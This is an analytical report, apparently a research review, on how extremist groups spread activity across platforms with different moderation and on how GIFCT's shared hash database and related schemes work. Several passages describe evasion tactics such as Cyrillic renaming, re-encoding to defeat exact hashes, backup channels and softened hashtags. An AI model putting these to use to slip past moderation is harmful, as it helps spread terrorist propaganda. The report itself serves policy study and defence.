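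The map contains 768 groups, 742 of them on VKontakte. Of its 578 links, 502 connect two VKontakte groups, 64 connect two Facebook groups, and only 12 connect groups across the two platforms. The Ku Klux Klan's case shows how links between platforms can help a banned group return. Facebook had banned the Klan, but nearly 60 Klan groups remained on VKontakte. When Ukraine blocked VKontakte, a Klan group reappeared on Facebook with its name in Cyrillic letters, which made it harder for English-language software to detect.

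The network that Johnson and colleagues describe as highly interconnected must consist of at least 190 separate pieces, because it has 768 groups and only 578 links. Joining all the groups into a single network would take at least 767 links. A link also shows that a route exists, but not that anyone uses it. This matters for the group's later paper, *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence* (2025), which labels any other community that a hate group links to as "vulnerable mainstream", whether or not its members ever see the hateful material.

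The 2019 paper's model adds a prediction that the map alone could not provide: a strict platform may help hate spread on a lax one by removing some of the links between them. The model arranges *c* hate groups in a ring on the lax platform. Material can pass from neighbour to neighbour or take a shortcut through the strict platform. Each shortcut carries a cost, *R*, for the risk that moderators will notice it, and this cost rises with the number of links to the strict platform, *ρ*. For a large ring, the paper's formula for the average shortest route is close to:

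average route ≈ *R* + 2*c*/*ρ* − 1

Removing links puts the nearest shortcut farther away, so 2*c*/*ρ* rises, but it also makes the remaining shortcuts less conspicuous, so *R* falls. In a ring of 1,000 groups where *R* increases by one step for every five links, the full formula gives an average route of about 48 steps with 200 links. Cutting the links to 100 shortens the average to 38, so material spreads more easily. Cutting them to 50 raises it again to about 47.

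Partial enforcement can therefore backfire in the model, while more thorough enforcement reverses the damage. Which outcome applies to Facebook depends on how quickly the risk rises with the number of links, a relationship the model assumes. The actual map has only 12 links between the platforms, which may have been too few for the harmful case to apply to Facebook. The model also predicts that separate moderation on many platforms will create isolated "dark pools" of hate, but the paper does not measure any.

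Johnson and colleagues propose four policies that platforms could adopt without sharing sensitive data:

- ban small hate groups first, before they merge into large ones
- ban a small, randomly chosen fraction of the users in hate groups
- encourage opponents of hate to form groups and argue with the hate groups
- exploit disagreements between hate groups, such as white supremacists who differ over a united Europe

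The paper tests all four proposals only in simulations. One proposal is to ban a small fraction of users at random, but the simulated bans remove 10%, 30% or 50% of users. Encouraging opponents could also conflict with automated moderation, because all five commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate speech.

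## How extremist groups divide their activity between strict and lax platforms

Extremist groups often use several platforms at once and post different material on each. Mitts explains this pattern in *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025). According to Olaizola Rosenblat's review, the book draws on data on 114 militant and hate organisations across 67 platforms. It includes case studies of the Islamic State, the Taliban, QAnon and the Proud Boys, a far-right group in the United States.

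Mitts starts from the uneven pressure that regulation puts on large and small platforms. She argues that extremist groups look for the best combination of a large audience and tolerance for their content. Lax platforms also help them recruit, because people banned elsewhere arrive with a grievance. Groups tone down their messages to stay on strict platforms.

Mitts told Wang (2025) in *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem* that groups with very different ideologies adapt in much the same way, which she attributes to the structure of the online environment. Imitation could also explain some of the similarity. *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown* (Ayad, 2024) describes a channel in a neo-Nazi network that circulated material from al-Qaeda and Hamas.

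There is good evidence that small platforms face less regulation than large ones. *Addressing Illegal Harms on Small and Emerging Platforms* (2025), by the extremism research organisation ISD, found that online safety laws generally lack risk-based rules for small, high-risk services comparable to those for large services.

Each platform's strictness is harder to establish, since companies may not enforce the written prohibitions that Mitts counts. Olaizola Rosenblat adds that groups may choose platforms based on experience or hearsay. TamTam, a Russian messaging app, prohibited the promotion of extremism, but neo-Nazis moved there in 2022 because they believed it removed nothing.

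### Reach and tolerance

A simple formula shows why a group might avoid both the largest platform and the laxest one:

expected audience = reach × chance of staying up

Reach is the number of users who would see a post if it stayed up. Suppose a group wants to publish a violent video and can choose between three platforms.

| Platform | Reach | Chance of staying up | Expected audience |
|---|---|---|---|
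| Large and strict | 100 million | 2% | 2 million |
| Medium-sized and fairly lax | 20 million | 60% | 12 million |
| Small and unmoderated | 1 million | 100% | 1 million |

The medium-sized platform is the best single choice, but posting on the large one as well increases the expected audience. That audience is 14 million if the two platforms have no users in common, and still about 13.8 million if everyone on the medium-sized platform also uses the large one, because few people would see the video twice.

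The group may gain more by posting different things on each platform. Suppose a mild message has a 50% chance of staying up on the large platform, which gives it an expected audience of 50 million. If 10% of those people follow a link to the medium-sized platform, where the video has a 60% chance of being available, 3 million of them see it, compared with 2 million if the group had posted it on the large platform. If fewer than about 7% follow the link, the video gets fewer views this way than it would on the large platform. The group might still prefer the mild message, since a ban would take away its account and all its followers.

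Mitts described a similar division of labour to Wang. Groups use small platforms to organise and mobilise, and put more innocuous content on Facebook, X and YouTube to reach a wider public.

This trade-off disappears when a large platform is also tolerant. In the example, the large platform would match the medium-sized one if 12% of violent videos stayed up instead of 2%. A platform that removes 88% of them could therefore be as attractive as a much laxer competitor with a fifth of its users. X under Elon Musk combines reach with tolerance, and Olaizola Rosenblat says the same of Telegram. Mitts acknowledges the change at X, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Safe Havens for Hate*.

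Early data did not show extremists rushing back to X. Winter's *The 'Great Migration'* tracked links in far-right channels and forums after Musk's purchase. Links to Twitter spiked several times in November 2022 but did not stay high, and most led to posts of interest rather than to the groups' own accounts. The data cover only the first few weeks, before groups could know how Musk would enforce the rules.

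The formula also measures a platform's value only by audience size. Encryption, anonymity and voice chat can matter as much, and Olaizola Rosenblat objects that Mitts mentions such features without including them in her general conclusions. The dataset appears to exclude WhatsApp and other messaging services that people regard as private, as well as gaming platforms, where strangers can talk to each other live. A group that recruits mainly through games would look less active in the data than it is.

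### The Islamic State's move from Twitter to Telegram

Jihadist groups kept separate spaces for supporters and for the public long before Telegram existed. *Navigating Beyond the Digital Safe Haven* (Bolpagni and Fisher, 2026) quotes a jihadist writer who warned in 2013 that supporters would always be "mere guests" on social media. He advised them to spread their message there but keep their own forums as a base.

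In 2015, Islamic State supporters began to move their internal communication from Twitter to Telegram, which offered encryption, private groups that vetted new members, and little moderation. They kept using Twitter, which had more users, for outreach. Supporters thus divided their activity between the two platforms, much as Mitts's theory predicts.

Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated two operations against jihadist networks on Telegram, in October 2018 and November 2019. The second also involved Google, Twitter and Facebook, and led to more than 26,000 items being flagged or removed. *How Telegram disruption impacts jihadist platform migration*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, measured the effects using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups.

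The 2018 operation had only a modest effect on activity, and supporters responded by posting more links to other platforms. After the 2019 operation, both posts and links fell sharply and stayed low. Supporters opened many more replacement channels than in 2018, but these did not last.

| Channels created after the operation | October 2018 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of new channels | 12 | 105 |
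| Average life | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per day | 4.6 | 56.8 |
| Posts per channel (life × daily posts) | about 1,400 | about 800 |

These figures give a rough measure of how well backup accounts work. Supporters posted about 12 times as fast to make up for each channel's short life, but a typical channel still produced fewer posts, and its followers had to find a new one every two weeks. CREST attributes the difference to sustained pressure after 2019. National authorities also took action offline, so the figures do not isolate the effect of moderation.

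Supporters then tried several other services, including Twitter, TamTam and Rocket.Chat. Rocket.Chat is workplace chat software that an organisation can run on its own server, without moderation by an outside company. Islamic State supporters had used such a server since December 2018, almost a year before the larger Europol operation made it more important.

Bolpagni and Fisher collected all 89,991 links that 678 people had posted across 290 rooms on the server up to October 2024. About 21% led to other parts of the server, 14% led to Telegram, and many of the rest led to archives and file-storage sites. Supporters kept directing each other to Telegram, a stricter platform, even though nobody removed their posts on the server. The server is hard to find and join, which suits committed members but makes it a poor place to reach the public.

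The count covers links posted, not links followed, so it doesn't measure how many people moved between platforms. Different rooms also linked to different sites, which makes a single strategy less likely. Bolpagni and Fisher think users' own choices explain part of the variation that other researchers might attribute to enforcement.

Much of this sharing is unofficial. The server had no continuously active room for the Islamic State's official media, but many supporter-run outlets had their own. Mitts also found that groups rely more on unofficial accounts when several platforms tighten their rules together. Removing the official account then achieves less, because people with no formal connection to the group post the same video.

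*Digital Aftershocks* (2025), from the NYU Center for Business and Human Rights, found that violent Islamist groups still divide their activity between platforms, using decentralised services such as Rocket.Chat while spreading symbolic propaganda elsewhere. It also found that these groups face stricter moderation than domestic extremists, so other groups may behave differently.

### Recruitment and softer messages

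Mitts bases her claim about recruitment partly on a comparison of suspended and unsuspended Twitter users on Gab. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025) reports that the suspended users posted more hate and engaged more with content from the Oath Keepers, a US militia. This is consistent with recruitment through grievance, but users can engage with a militia's posts without joining it.

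Extremist groups can also recruit on strict platforms before those platforms act against them. According to Kirkus Reviews, the Proud Boys had about 50,000 followers on Facebook by the time it began removing their pages in 2018. Late enforcement therefore gave the group an audience it could try to move to other sites.

QAnon's use of the slogan "Save the Children" shows how a group can recruit on a strict platform with a softer message. In July 2020, Twitter banned or restricted thousands of QAnon accounts and stopped showing QAnon content in its trends and search results. QAnon followers had taken up #SaveTheChildren and #SaveOurChildren, which sounded like ordinary appeals against child abuse. PolitiFact reported that these were the only two hashtags associated with QAnon still gaining traction a month after Twitter's action.

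*Characterizing Online Engagement with Disinformation and Conspiracies* (2021) tested for such substitution more systematically. It divided the daily use of each of the QAnon accounts' 10,000 most-used hashtags by the accounts' total tweets, so that a general fall in posting would not look like a change of vocabulary. A regression discontinuity analysis found that some hashtags declined after Twitter's restrictions and others rose. Some of the rises may reflect election news rather than evasion, since the restrictions came during a presidential campaign.

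The slogan "Save the Children" was hard to moderate because many people used it sincerely. It also seems to have brought in newcomers. Deccan Herald's *How ‘Save the Children’ is keeping QAnon alive* cites the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, who found that traffic to several core pieces of QAnon content surged after months of decline. One was a YouTube video that many believers said had first got them interested in the movement.

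People kept using the slogan after the 2020 crackdown. *#SaveTheChildren*, a pilot study of 121,984 posts on X between January 2022 and March 2023, found that conspiratorial posts received twice as many reposts as the others. Musk took over the platform midway through that period, so the result is weak evidence about evasion under strict rules, but it does suggest that genuine campaigners had lost control of their hashtag.

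A softened message may also do less harm than the original. Someone who sees only a slogan against child abuse has not encountered QAnon's claims. The harm depends on how many people go on to the conspiracy theory itself. Traffic to core QAnon content rose, which suggests that some did, but does not show what share.

### TamTam's removals

Mitts's theory implies that a small platform will become a refuge when a larger one tightens its rules. TamTam twice refused to become one. In November 2019, after the Europol operation, the Islamic State used the app to claim responsibility for a knife attack near London Bridge. *Russian messaging services Telegram and TamTam shut down terror group channels* (Aris, 2019) reports that TamTam blocked hundreds of channels within 24 hours of learning about them. Supporters soon returned to Telegram, although it was now much harder for them to use.

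The second case involved Terrorgram, a network of neo-Nazi Telegram channels that promoted terrorist attacks. Its members were "accelerationists", who want violence to hasten the collapse of society. Some administrators had opened backup channels on TamTam by July 2022, while Telegram was removing their channels every week. Telegram began removing channels more aggressively that November, about a month after a Terrorgram follower attacked a gay bar in Bratislava, and the administrators began to promote TamTam as their new platform.

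TamTam removed 18 channels after the Counter Extremism Project reported them, according to the group's *TamTam Deletes Channels Promoting Neo-Nazi Accelerationism And Terror*. Winter describes wider removals in the first week of December, after which even the strongest supporters of the move returned to Telegram.

Stabile treats TamTam as an exception to Mitts's pattern and suggests studying how close monitoring and public pressure can stop extremist content from spreading to smaller platforms. TamTam did not belong to GIFCT, the industry's counter-terrorism forum, so membership cannot explain its response. But the groups' return to Telegram fits the reach–tolerance formula well, because once their channels were unlikely to survive on TamTam, Telegram's larger reach made it the better choice again, even though it had become stricter.

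The removals were far from complete. The research note *TamTam* (2023) identified nine channels that regularly carried extremist content on the app between December 2022 and February 2023. Their 1,016 relevant posts had about 3.37 million views, though some people will have viewed several posts or the same post more than once. Channels claiming affiliation with the Islamic State accounted for about 2.42 million of the views, and they used the app mainly as a video archive.

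Nearly all the jihadist posts were in Arabic, whereas the far-right posts were mostly in English. TamTam may therefore have dealt better with a conspicuous network that a campaign group had reported than with an archive that drew less outside attention. Winter acknowledges that both kinds of network remained on TamTam but says they were much smaller than elsewhere. He concludes that a platform can stop a sudden mass arrival more easily than a community that has grown there slowly.

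### Telegram since 2024

Telegram removed Islamic State channels for years while tolerating much else. *DarkGram* (2024) reported 339 cybercrime channels to Telegram with detailed evidence, but Telegram removed only 64 (19%). *Telegram's toxic recommendations perpetuate extremism* (2024), by the US civil rights organisation SPLC, found that the platform recommended extremist channels to users and enforced its rules unevenly between jihadist and white supremacist content.

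In August 2024, French authorities arrested Telegram's founder and chief executive, Pavel Durov. ProPublica reported that the company then deleted a statement saying it would not comply with law enforcement requests about users in private chats. *Is Telegram’s Privacy Shift Driving Extremists Toward SimpleX?* (Argentino, 2024) reports that in September, Telegram said it would give users' IP addresses and phone numbers to authorities that presented valid legal orders.

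Telegram also increased removals, blocking more than 44 million groups and channels in 2025, almost 2.7 times as many as in 2024, according to www1.ru's *Telegram blocked over 100,000 channels and groups in 24 hours* (2026). By early September 2026, Telegram's own count for the year had reached almost 25 million, or about 100,000 a day, compared with about 120,000 a day in 2025. Only 173,437 of the communities blocked in 2026, or 0.7%, were terrorist-related, so the totals are a poor measure of action against extremists.

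In *Remaining and Expanding*, Bolpagni (2025) used daily counts published by a Telegram channel and found that bans linked to the Islamic State rose by about 240% between August 2024 and June 2025, with 208,689 bots and channels removed. Part of the increase may come from the same supporters repeatedly losing replacement channels, as happened in 2019.

Islamic State supporters looked for alternatives but did not abandon Telegram. In January 2025, one of the group's magazines still praised Telegram's "unique benefits". Some supporters tried SimpleX Chat, a messaging app designed for privacy. By mid-2025, Bolpagni found only about 20 channels and chats there, excluding duplicates, and many of their links led back to Telegram.

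In July 2025, a pro-Islamic State outlet that gives technical advice told supporters to leave SimpleX. The outlet feared that the app exposed users' data, and found it suspicious that a British company had left supporters' propaganda untouched. Other supporters disputed the warning. The episode shows a limit of the reach–tolerance formula, because extremists may take a lack of moderation as a sign of surveillance.

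Neo-Nazi accelerationists also tried a new encrypted app after Durov's arrest. Ayad tracked a Telegram channel with more than 13,000 subscribers, which began moving to the app in mid-September 2024. By early October, it had fewer than 1,000 subscribers there. At those sizes, moving would increase a post's expected reach only if the post were at least 13 times as likely to stay up on the new app. The app had no public search, so the group still had to advertise on Telegram or another platform to find recruits.

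Posts from accelerationist accounts fell by nearly 72% between August and November 2024, according to ISD's *Dismantling digital terror* (2025). ISD attributes most of the decline to the arrests of Terrorgram's leaders, which came just after Durov's. Telegram was changing its policies in the same weeks, so the decline does not measure the effect of moderation alone. ISD also found that Telegram remained the most popular platform among violent extremists in the United States.

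Cybercriminals, who have different aims but similar reasons to avoid moderation, show the same attachment to Telegram. CyberInsider's *Telegram's tightened moderation failed to dislodge cybercrime* describes a study by the security company Check Point, which counted invitation links in underground communities over three months. Telegram had about 3 million mentions, compared with 153,000 for the chat service Discord and 3,000 for SimpleX. The count excludes private conversations, which are the main use of the alternatives. One Russian-speaking group moved to SimpleX in early 2025 but returned when its followers did not join it. Other groups stayed on Telegram and prepared backup channels to use after the next removal.

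## How shared hash databases work

When an extremist group posts the same video on ten platforms and each company looks for it separately, the video can stay up on some platforms long after others have removed it. Hash-sharing pools the fingerprints of files already judged harmful, so that when one company finds a file, the others can recognise it. The companies keep their own rules, but recognising the same files tends to make their enforcement more alike. GIFCT has the main industry database for terrorist material.

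### How members share a hash

Suppose a video site that belongs to GIFCT finds a film in which the Islamic State celebrates an attack. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) sets out what happens next:

1. The site computes a hash of the film.
2. If the film meets GIFCT's criteria, the site adds the hash to the database with labels, such as "glorification of terrorist acts". It does not share the film or any data about the person who uploaded it.
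3. Someone uploads the film to a file-storage service that is also a member. The service computes a hash of the upload and compares it with the database.
4. If the hashes match, the service sends the file to a human reviewer, who confirms the match and acts under the service's own rules.

Adding a hash to the database does not automatically remove anything from other platforms. A storage service might delete a matching film and close the account that uploaded it, while another member might leave up a news report that shows part of the film. Members can also record whether they agree with a hash's labels, according to GIFCT's description of the database.

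The system relies on hashes being hard to reverse, because otherwise companies that share them would in effect be sharing the films. In *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, acknowledged signs that AI systems could reverse-engineer some hashing methods.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

The database holds two kinds of hash. An exact (or cryptographic) hash identifies one particular file, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A match is therefore almost certainly correct, but anyone can avoid a match by saving a video at a slightly lower quality. Exact hashes are quick to compute and take up little space.

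Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to an image. A typical method shrinks the image, discards the colour and measures 256 features of the pattern of light and dark. It writes 1 for each feature above the median and 0 for each one below, which gives a 256-bit hash. Saving the image at lower quality mostly affects fine detail, so only the bits for features closest to the median are likely to flip. Software can hash individual video frames in the same way.

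To compare two images, the software counts the bits that differ. The table shows invented examples for a platform that treats 31 or fewer differing bits as a match.

| Uploaded image | Differing bits | Match at 31? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 0 | Yes |
| Re-encoded copy | 12 | Yes |
| Copy with a thick border and a caption | 45 | No |
| Unrelated image | 120 | No |

Raising the threshold to 50 would catch the copy with the border, but it would also produce more false matches with images that look similar, such as a different speech filmed in front of the same flag. Reviewers would spend more time on harmless files, and a platform that removes matches automatically would delete some of them.

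As a rough calculation, if each bit were as random as a coin toss, two unrelated images would differ in 128 bits on average and would practically never differ in 31 or fewer. At a threshold of 80, the chance of a false match would be about one in a billion. But a platform that checks 100 million uploads a day against 400,000 images makes 40 trillion comparisons, so it would get about 38,000 false matches a day. Real images often share a layout, so false matches start to cause trouble at lower thresholds than this calculation suggests.

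Hashes made by different methods cannot be compared. A platform that uses Microsoft's PhotoDNA cannot check its uploads against a list made with Facebook's PDQ, so a file may need several hashes. The *Annual transparency report 2025* of the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works to protect children online, lists a project to make video hashes interoperable.

### What the database contains

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced GIFCT on 26 June 2017, according to its *About* page. By that December, GIFCT counted 40,000 pieces of content in the database. The number had reached about 370,000 by early 2023 and 408,000 by the end of 2024.

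At the end of 2025, the latest count, the database still held about 408,000 distinct items, made up of 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. It held about 2.4 million hashes, or about six per item. The number of hashes grew by about 123,500 during 2025, but the number of distinct items did not grow. Either most of the new hashes belonged to items already in the database, or members removed about as many items as they added.

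An "item" is a visually distinct image or video, so one recording can account for hundreds of items if people crop it, add captions or film it from a screen. The size of the database is therefore a poor measure of how many different pieces of propaganda it covers.

At first, GIFCT accepted only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. This strongly biased the database toward Islamist groups. GIFCT acknowledges the same bias in the wider counter-terrorism field. In 2019 it began to accept recordings that attackers had made of their own violence. After a review by GIFCT (2021), it added attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda PDFs and links to pages that host such material. GIFCT intends the criteria to cover only severe content that most members agree on.

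About 92% of the hashes have a behaviour label. Of these, 76% are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, 16% as graphic violence, 6% as recruitment or instruction, and 2% as imminent and credible threats. The database therefore mainly helps platforms stop propaganda from recirculating, and does much less to warn them of imminent attacks.

Other members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes by the end of 2025. Most of them agreed with the labels, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because nobody had recorded a second opinion on the other 98%. Hashes also become harder to check over time because GIFCT does not store the original files and members delete theirs when their retention periods end. Some members then withdraw the hash as well.

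### Christchurch and incident response

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast, and the original had about 4,000 in total before Facebook removed it, according to Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

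Rosen (2019), Facebook's vice president of product management, wrote in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the company took down the original video within minutes of hearing from the police. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) reported that it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Screen recordings were harder to detect, so Facebook also began matching the soundtrack. It shared more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video through GIFCT's database.

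The attack changed GIFCT as well as its criteria. GIFCT (2019) announced new measures that July, based on its members' commitments under the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies to act against terrorist content online. By mid-2020 it had become an independent organisation. It also created a procedure for responding to attacks, the Incident Response Framework, which it revised in September 2025. The framework now has three types of activation:

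- A *perpetrator content incident* applies when an attacker or accomplice has produced material such as a livestream of the killing. Members can then add hashes of it to the database.
- A *digital footprint incident* applies when the attacker was very active online but made no recording or other media during the attack.
- An *incident advisory* applies when the facts are very unclear or the event has no obvious end.

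The table combines GIFCT's annual figures with its *Incident Response Activity*, a running list of activations. The last column counts activations in response to attackers' own recordings, including activations under the older procedures.

| Year | Members at end of period | Activations | Over attackers' recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| 2025 | 39 | 14 | 2 |
| 2026, to November | 44 | 28 | 10 |

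The total for 2024 comes from GIFCT's report for that year. GIFCT's running list now omits two of that year's seven activations, those in Mumbai and Aleppo. The rise since then does not prove that attacks became more common, because the 2025 revision widened the range of events that GIFCT covers. The last column is a better guide to the demand for hash-sharing, though the numbers are small.

Members add much more material after some attacks than others. GIFCT's list dates one attack in San Diego to 18 May 2026, and GIFCT activated the procedure at 11:18 the next morning. Members added about 110 distinct items over the following 46 hours, according to GIFCT (2026). After an attack in Schongau, Germany, that July, they added about four in 23 hours (GIFCT, *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event*, 2026). GIFCT decides when to end an activation partly by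 how often people are still trying to upload new versions.

People can keep making new versions of an attack recording for years. At the end of 2025, about 13% of all hashes in the database came from 13 attacks. A 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, accounted for 119,764 hashes and the Christchurch attack for 90,772, while a 2023 attack in Louisville, Kentucky, accounted for three. Sharing hashes matters most for the small number of recordings that people repeatedly alter and re-upload.

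### Members and governance

A company that wants to join GIFCT has to prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity in its public rules. It must also have a way to handle user reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to human rights. Three companies published their first transparency reports in 2025 while working with GIFCT's membership programme. Joining can therefore make platforms' procedures more alike even before they share any hashes.

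Seven platforms joined GIFCT in 2025: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. By September 2026, its *Membership* page also listed Bluesky, Linktree and Spotify. In November, GIFCT (2026) reported 44 member companies.

GIFCT members do not have to use the database. The group's 2025 report lists 23 members that use it or are connecting to it. The list counts Facebook, Instagram and their owner, Meta, separately, so the number of independent companies is smaller. TikTok is not on the list.

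GIFCT's operating board must approve each perpetrator content incident, so its members help decide which attacks lead to hash sharing. The four founding companies originally controlled the board. GIFCT's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) still listed X, formerly Twitter, as a board member. A year later, GIFCT named only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as board members, although it still listed X among the companies using the database.

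X left GIFCT altogether in 2025 "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", according to GIFCT. Only members can use the database, so X should have lost access to new hashes. X may still use its own list or another organisation's, and its departure doesn't mean it stopped removing terrorist videos.

Discord and the livestreaming site Twitch won two new elected seats on the board for 2026, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). In November 2026, members were voting again, with an additional elected seat. The elections give companies other than the founders a say, though the board still consists of technology companies, with outside experts advising it.

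### Other sharing schemes

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit, maintains a hash list of child sexual abuse material. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the foundation assessed 451,210 reports that year and found that 311,610 contained or led to such material. It added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, more than three-quarters of the number of distinct items in GIFCT's whole database.

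Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding Hash List Sizes* gives several reasons why terrorism lists are smaller than those for child sexual abuse material. Terrorist groups release material irregularly and through channels they control, and whether a file breaks the law or a platform's rules often depends on context. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal almost regardless of who posts it, whereas an Islamic State clip may appear in a documentary. Organisations that combat child abuse have also had decades to build legal frameworks and secure funding.

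Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative, maintains its own hash list for platforms. It has archived 53,990 verified files and hashed 213,512 pieces of content. The archive makes it possible to check the original when someone questions a hash. GIFCT relies on its members to check originals, although Thorley reported that GIFCT carried out its first sample review of hashes in 2022.

The Tech Coalition's programme, Lantern, shares information about accounts as well as files. Suppose an adult approaches a child in an online game and persuades the child to move to a messaging app. The conversation is new, so no hash will match it. But if the game company shares the adult's username or email address, the app's operator can look for the same person. Lantern can therefore help companies find people who use several platforms, which file hashes cannot do. Because this information can identify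 a particular person, a mistake in it may do more harm than a wrong hash.

By the end of 2025, companies had shared more than two million signals through Lantern, and these had supported over 350,000 enforcement actions, according to the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*. The actions in 2025 covered 31,504 accounts, 27,646 pieces of content and 17,778 web addresses.

| Scheme | What it shares | Reported size |
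|---|---|---|
| GIFCT database | Hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material | 408,000 distinct items and 2.4 million hashes |
| Internet Watch Foundation list | Hashes of child sexual abuse material | 317,101 images and videos added in 2025 |
| Tech Against Terrorism list | Hashes of terrorist material from a verified archive | 213,512 hashed pieces of content |
| Tech Coalition's Lantern | Account details, web addresses and signs of suspicious behaviour | More than 2 million signals |

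The sizes are not directly comparable, since the schemes count different things. A larger list is also not necessarily more useful, because a thousand hashes of a video people are uploading today may prevent more views than a million hashes of images nobody shares any more.

### Evidence of an effect

To measure what hash-sharing achieves, researchers would need to know how many uploads match a hash from another company, what the platform does about them, and whether people whose uploads fail then succeed elsewhere. GIFCT's account of the database for 2025 gives the number of hashes and their labels but not the number of matches or removals. Researchers therefore cannot use it to calculate a match rate or tell how often one member's hash helped another member.

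Critics have complained about this for years, as the title of the Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* suggests. Thorley also accepted that counting hashes was only a starting point for measuring the database's value. In 2024, a working group led by START, an American terrorism research centre, reviewed the database and recommended ways to make it more transparent and accurate. GIFCT planned to implement the recommendations in 2025, according to a summary of its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

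Facebook's Christchurch figures come closest to a success rate. Of the 1.5 million copies the company removed, it blocked 1.2 million (about 80%) at upload, so automated matching can block a known video on a very large scale. But the 1.5 million includes only copies that Facebook found, and nobody knows how many it missed. The figures also cover only Facebook's use of its own hashes on its own platforms, so they don't show how much the 800 versions it shared helped other companies.

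Even a complete count of matches would overstate the benefit of sharing, because platforms would have found some of the files anyway through their own classifiers or user reports. For those files, the benefit of sharing is only the views, if any, prevented by removing them earlier.

Displacement could reduce the benefit further. Suppose people try to post 1,000 copies of a video, 600 on platforms that use the database and 400 elsewhere. Without sharing, all of them stay up. With sharing, the participating platforms block 480 of their 600 copies, and half of the people blocked post the video on a platform outside the scheme instead (a displacement ratio of 0.5). Copies on the participating platforms fall by 80%, but the total falls by only 24%, from 1,000 to 760. Total views would probably fall by more than 24% if the outside platforms were smaller.

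None of the published figures from GIFCT, Facebook or the Tech Coalition estimates this total effect. Lantern's enforcement count is more informative than a count of hashes because it shows that companies acted on what they received. It does not show how many of the accounts they would have found without Lantern, or how many of the account holders opened new ones.

Platforms have joined GIFCT's database at different times, so if companies shared their data, researchers could run a difference-in-differences study of how long known files stay up before and after a platform connects. To measure displacement, they would have to search for the same files on platforms that don't use the database. X's departure might also offer a comparison, though X has changed so much else about its moderation that the result would be hard to interpret.

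### What hash-sharing cannot reach

A hash list can't identify a file until someone has found the file and added its hash. In a livestreamed attack, the broadcast itself and often the first copies spread before this happens. If someone later alters the video enough to avoid a match, the new version has to be found and added too.

The database also doesn't cover most written material. Its 200 text items come from PDFs, and GIFCT's method can recognise similar wording in them. This can identify a lightly edited manifesto, but not an ordinary hateful post. In 2023, Thorley described audio as another gap, and GIFCT planned for a group of members to work on audio and the sharing of web addresses in 2026.

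A platform can remove every copy of a video and still host posts that link to copies elsewhere. Bolpagni and Fisher found that many links on the Islamic State supporters' server led to archives and file-storage sites. The database could help there if the storage sites use it, and GIFCT's list includes Dropbox, MEGA and the text-hosting site JustPaste.it. If a file is on a site outside the scheme, people can still download and re-upload it, as they could with the copy of the Christchurch video that circulated on 8chan.

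Encryption creates a similar gap. Three of GIFCT's members offered end-to-end encrypted messaging at the end of 2025. With this encryption, a company's servers handle only scrambled data, so they cannot compute a useful hash of an image in a private chat. The company could check the image on the user's phone before encrypting it, but this would weaken the privacy encryption is meant to provide.

The platforms that attract banned users are the least likely to take part. A service that refuses to prohibit violent extremism cannot join GIFCT, and one that advertises its lack of moderation has little reason to join. In GIFCT's 2024 report, Ghayda Hassan, then chair of its advisory committee, wrote that the committee would keep looking for ways to engage platforms "at higher risk and with less interest in regulation". Telegram, where many extremist groups still gather, is not among the 23 members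 that GIFCT names as using or joining the database.

A member platform can also find a match in the database and leave the file up under its own rules. That may be the right decision for a news report, but the published figures do not show how often members do this, or why.

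## Whether platforms should moderate alike

Hash-sharing helps platforms recognise the same files, but each company still decides what to remove. Some researchers and politicians want more *convergence*, meaning more similar rules or enforcement across platforms. Economic models suggest that competition often does not push platforms toward the same rules. If it did, they would have little need to coordinate.

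### How users sort themselves between platforms

Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities*, modelled users who stay on a platform only if enough of its content suits them. The model places all content on a line, which might run from left-wing to right-wing or from mild to offensive. Each user posts from one point on the line and likes posts within a certain range. A user gains 1 from a post they like and loses *b* from one they dislike. The platform's recommendation system filters out some of the disliked posts and lets through a fraction, *λ*. The user joins if the share of posts on the platform that they like is at least

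θ = *λb* / (1 + *λb*)

Suppose a bad post bothers someone three times as much as a good one pleases them (*b* = 3). With no filtering (*λ* = 1), 75% of the platform's posts have to suit them. If the platform filters out two-thirds of the bad posts (*λ* = 1/3), 50% is enough.

The platform moderates by choosing a section of the line and banning everyone who posts from outside it. The remaining people then join or leave one at a time, and each decision changes the mix of posts for everyone else.

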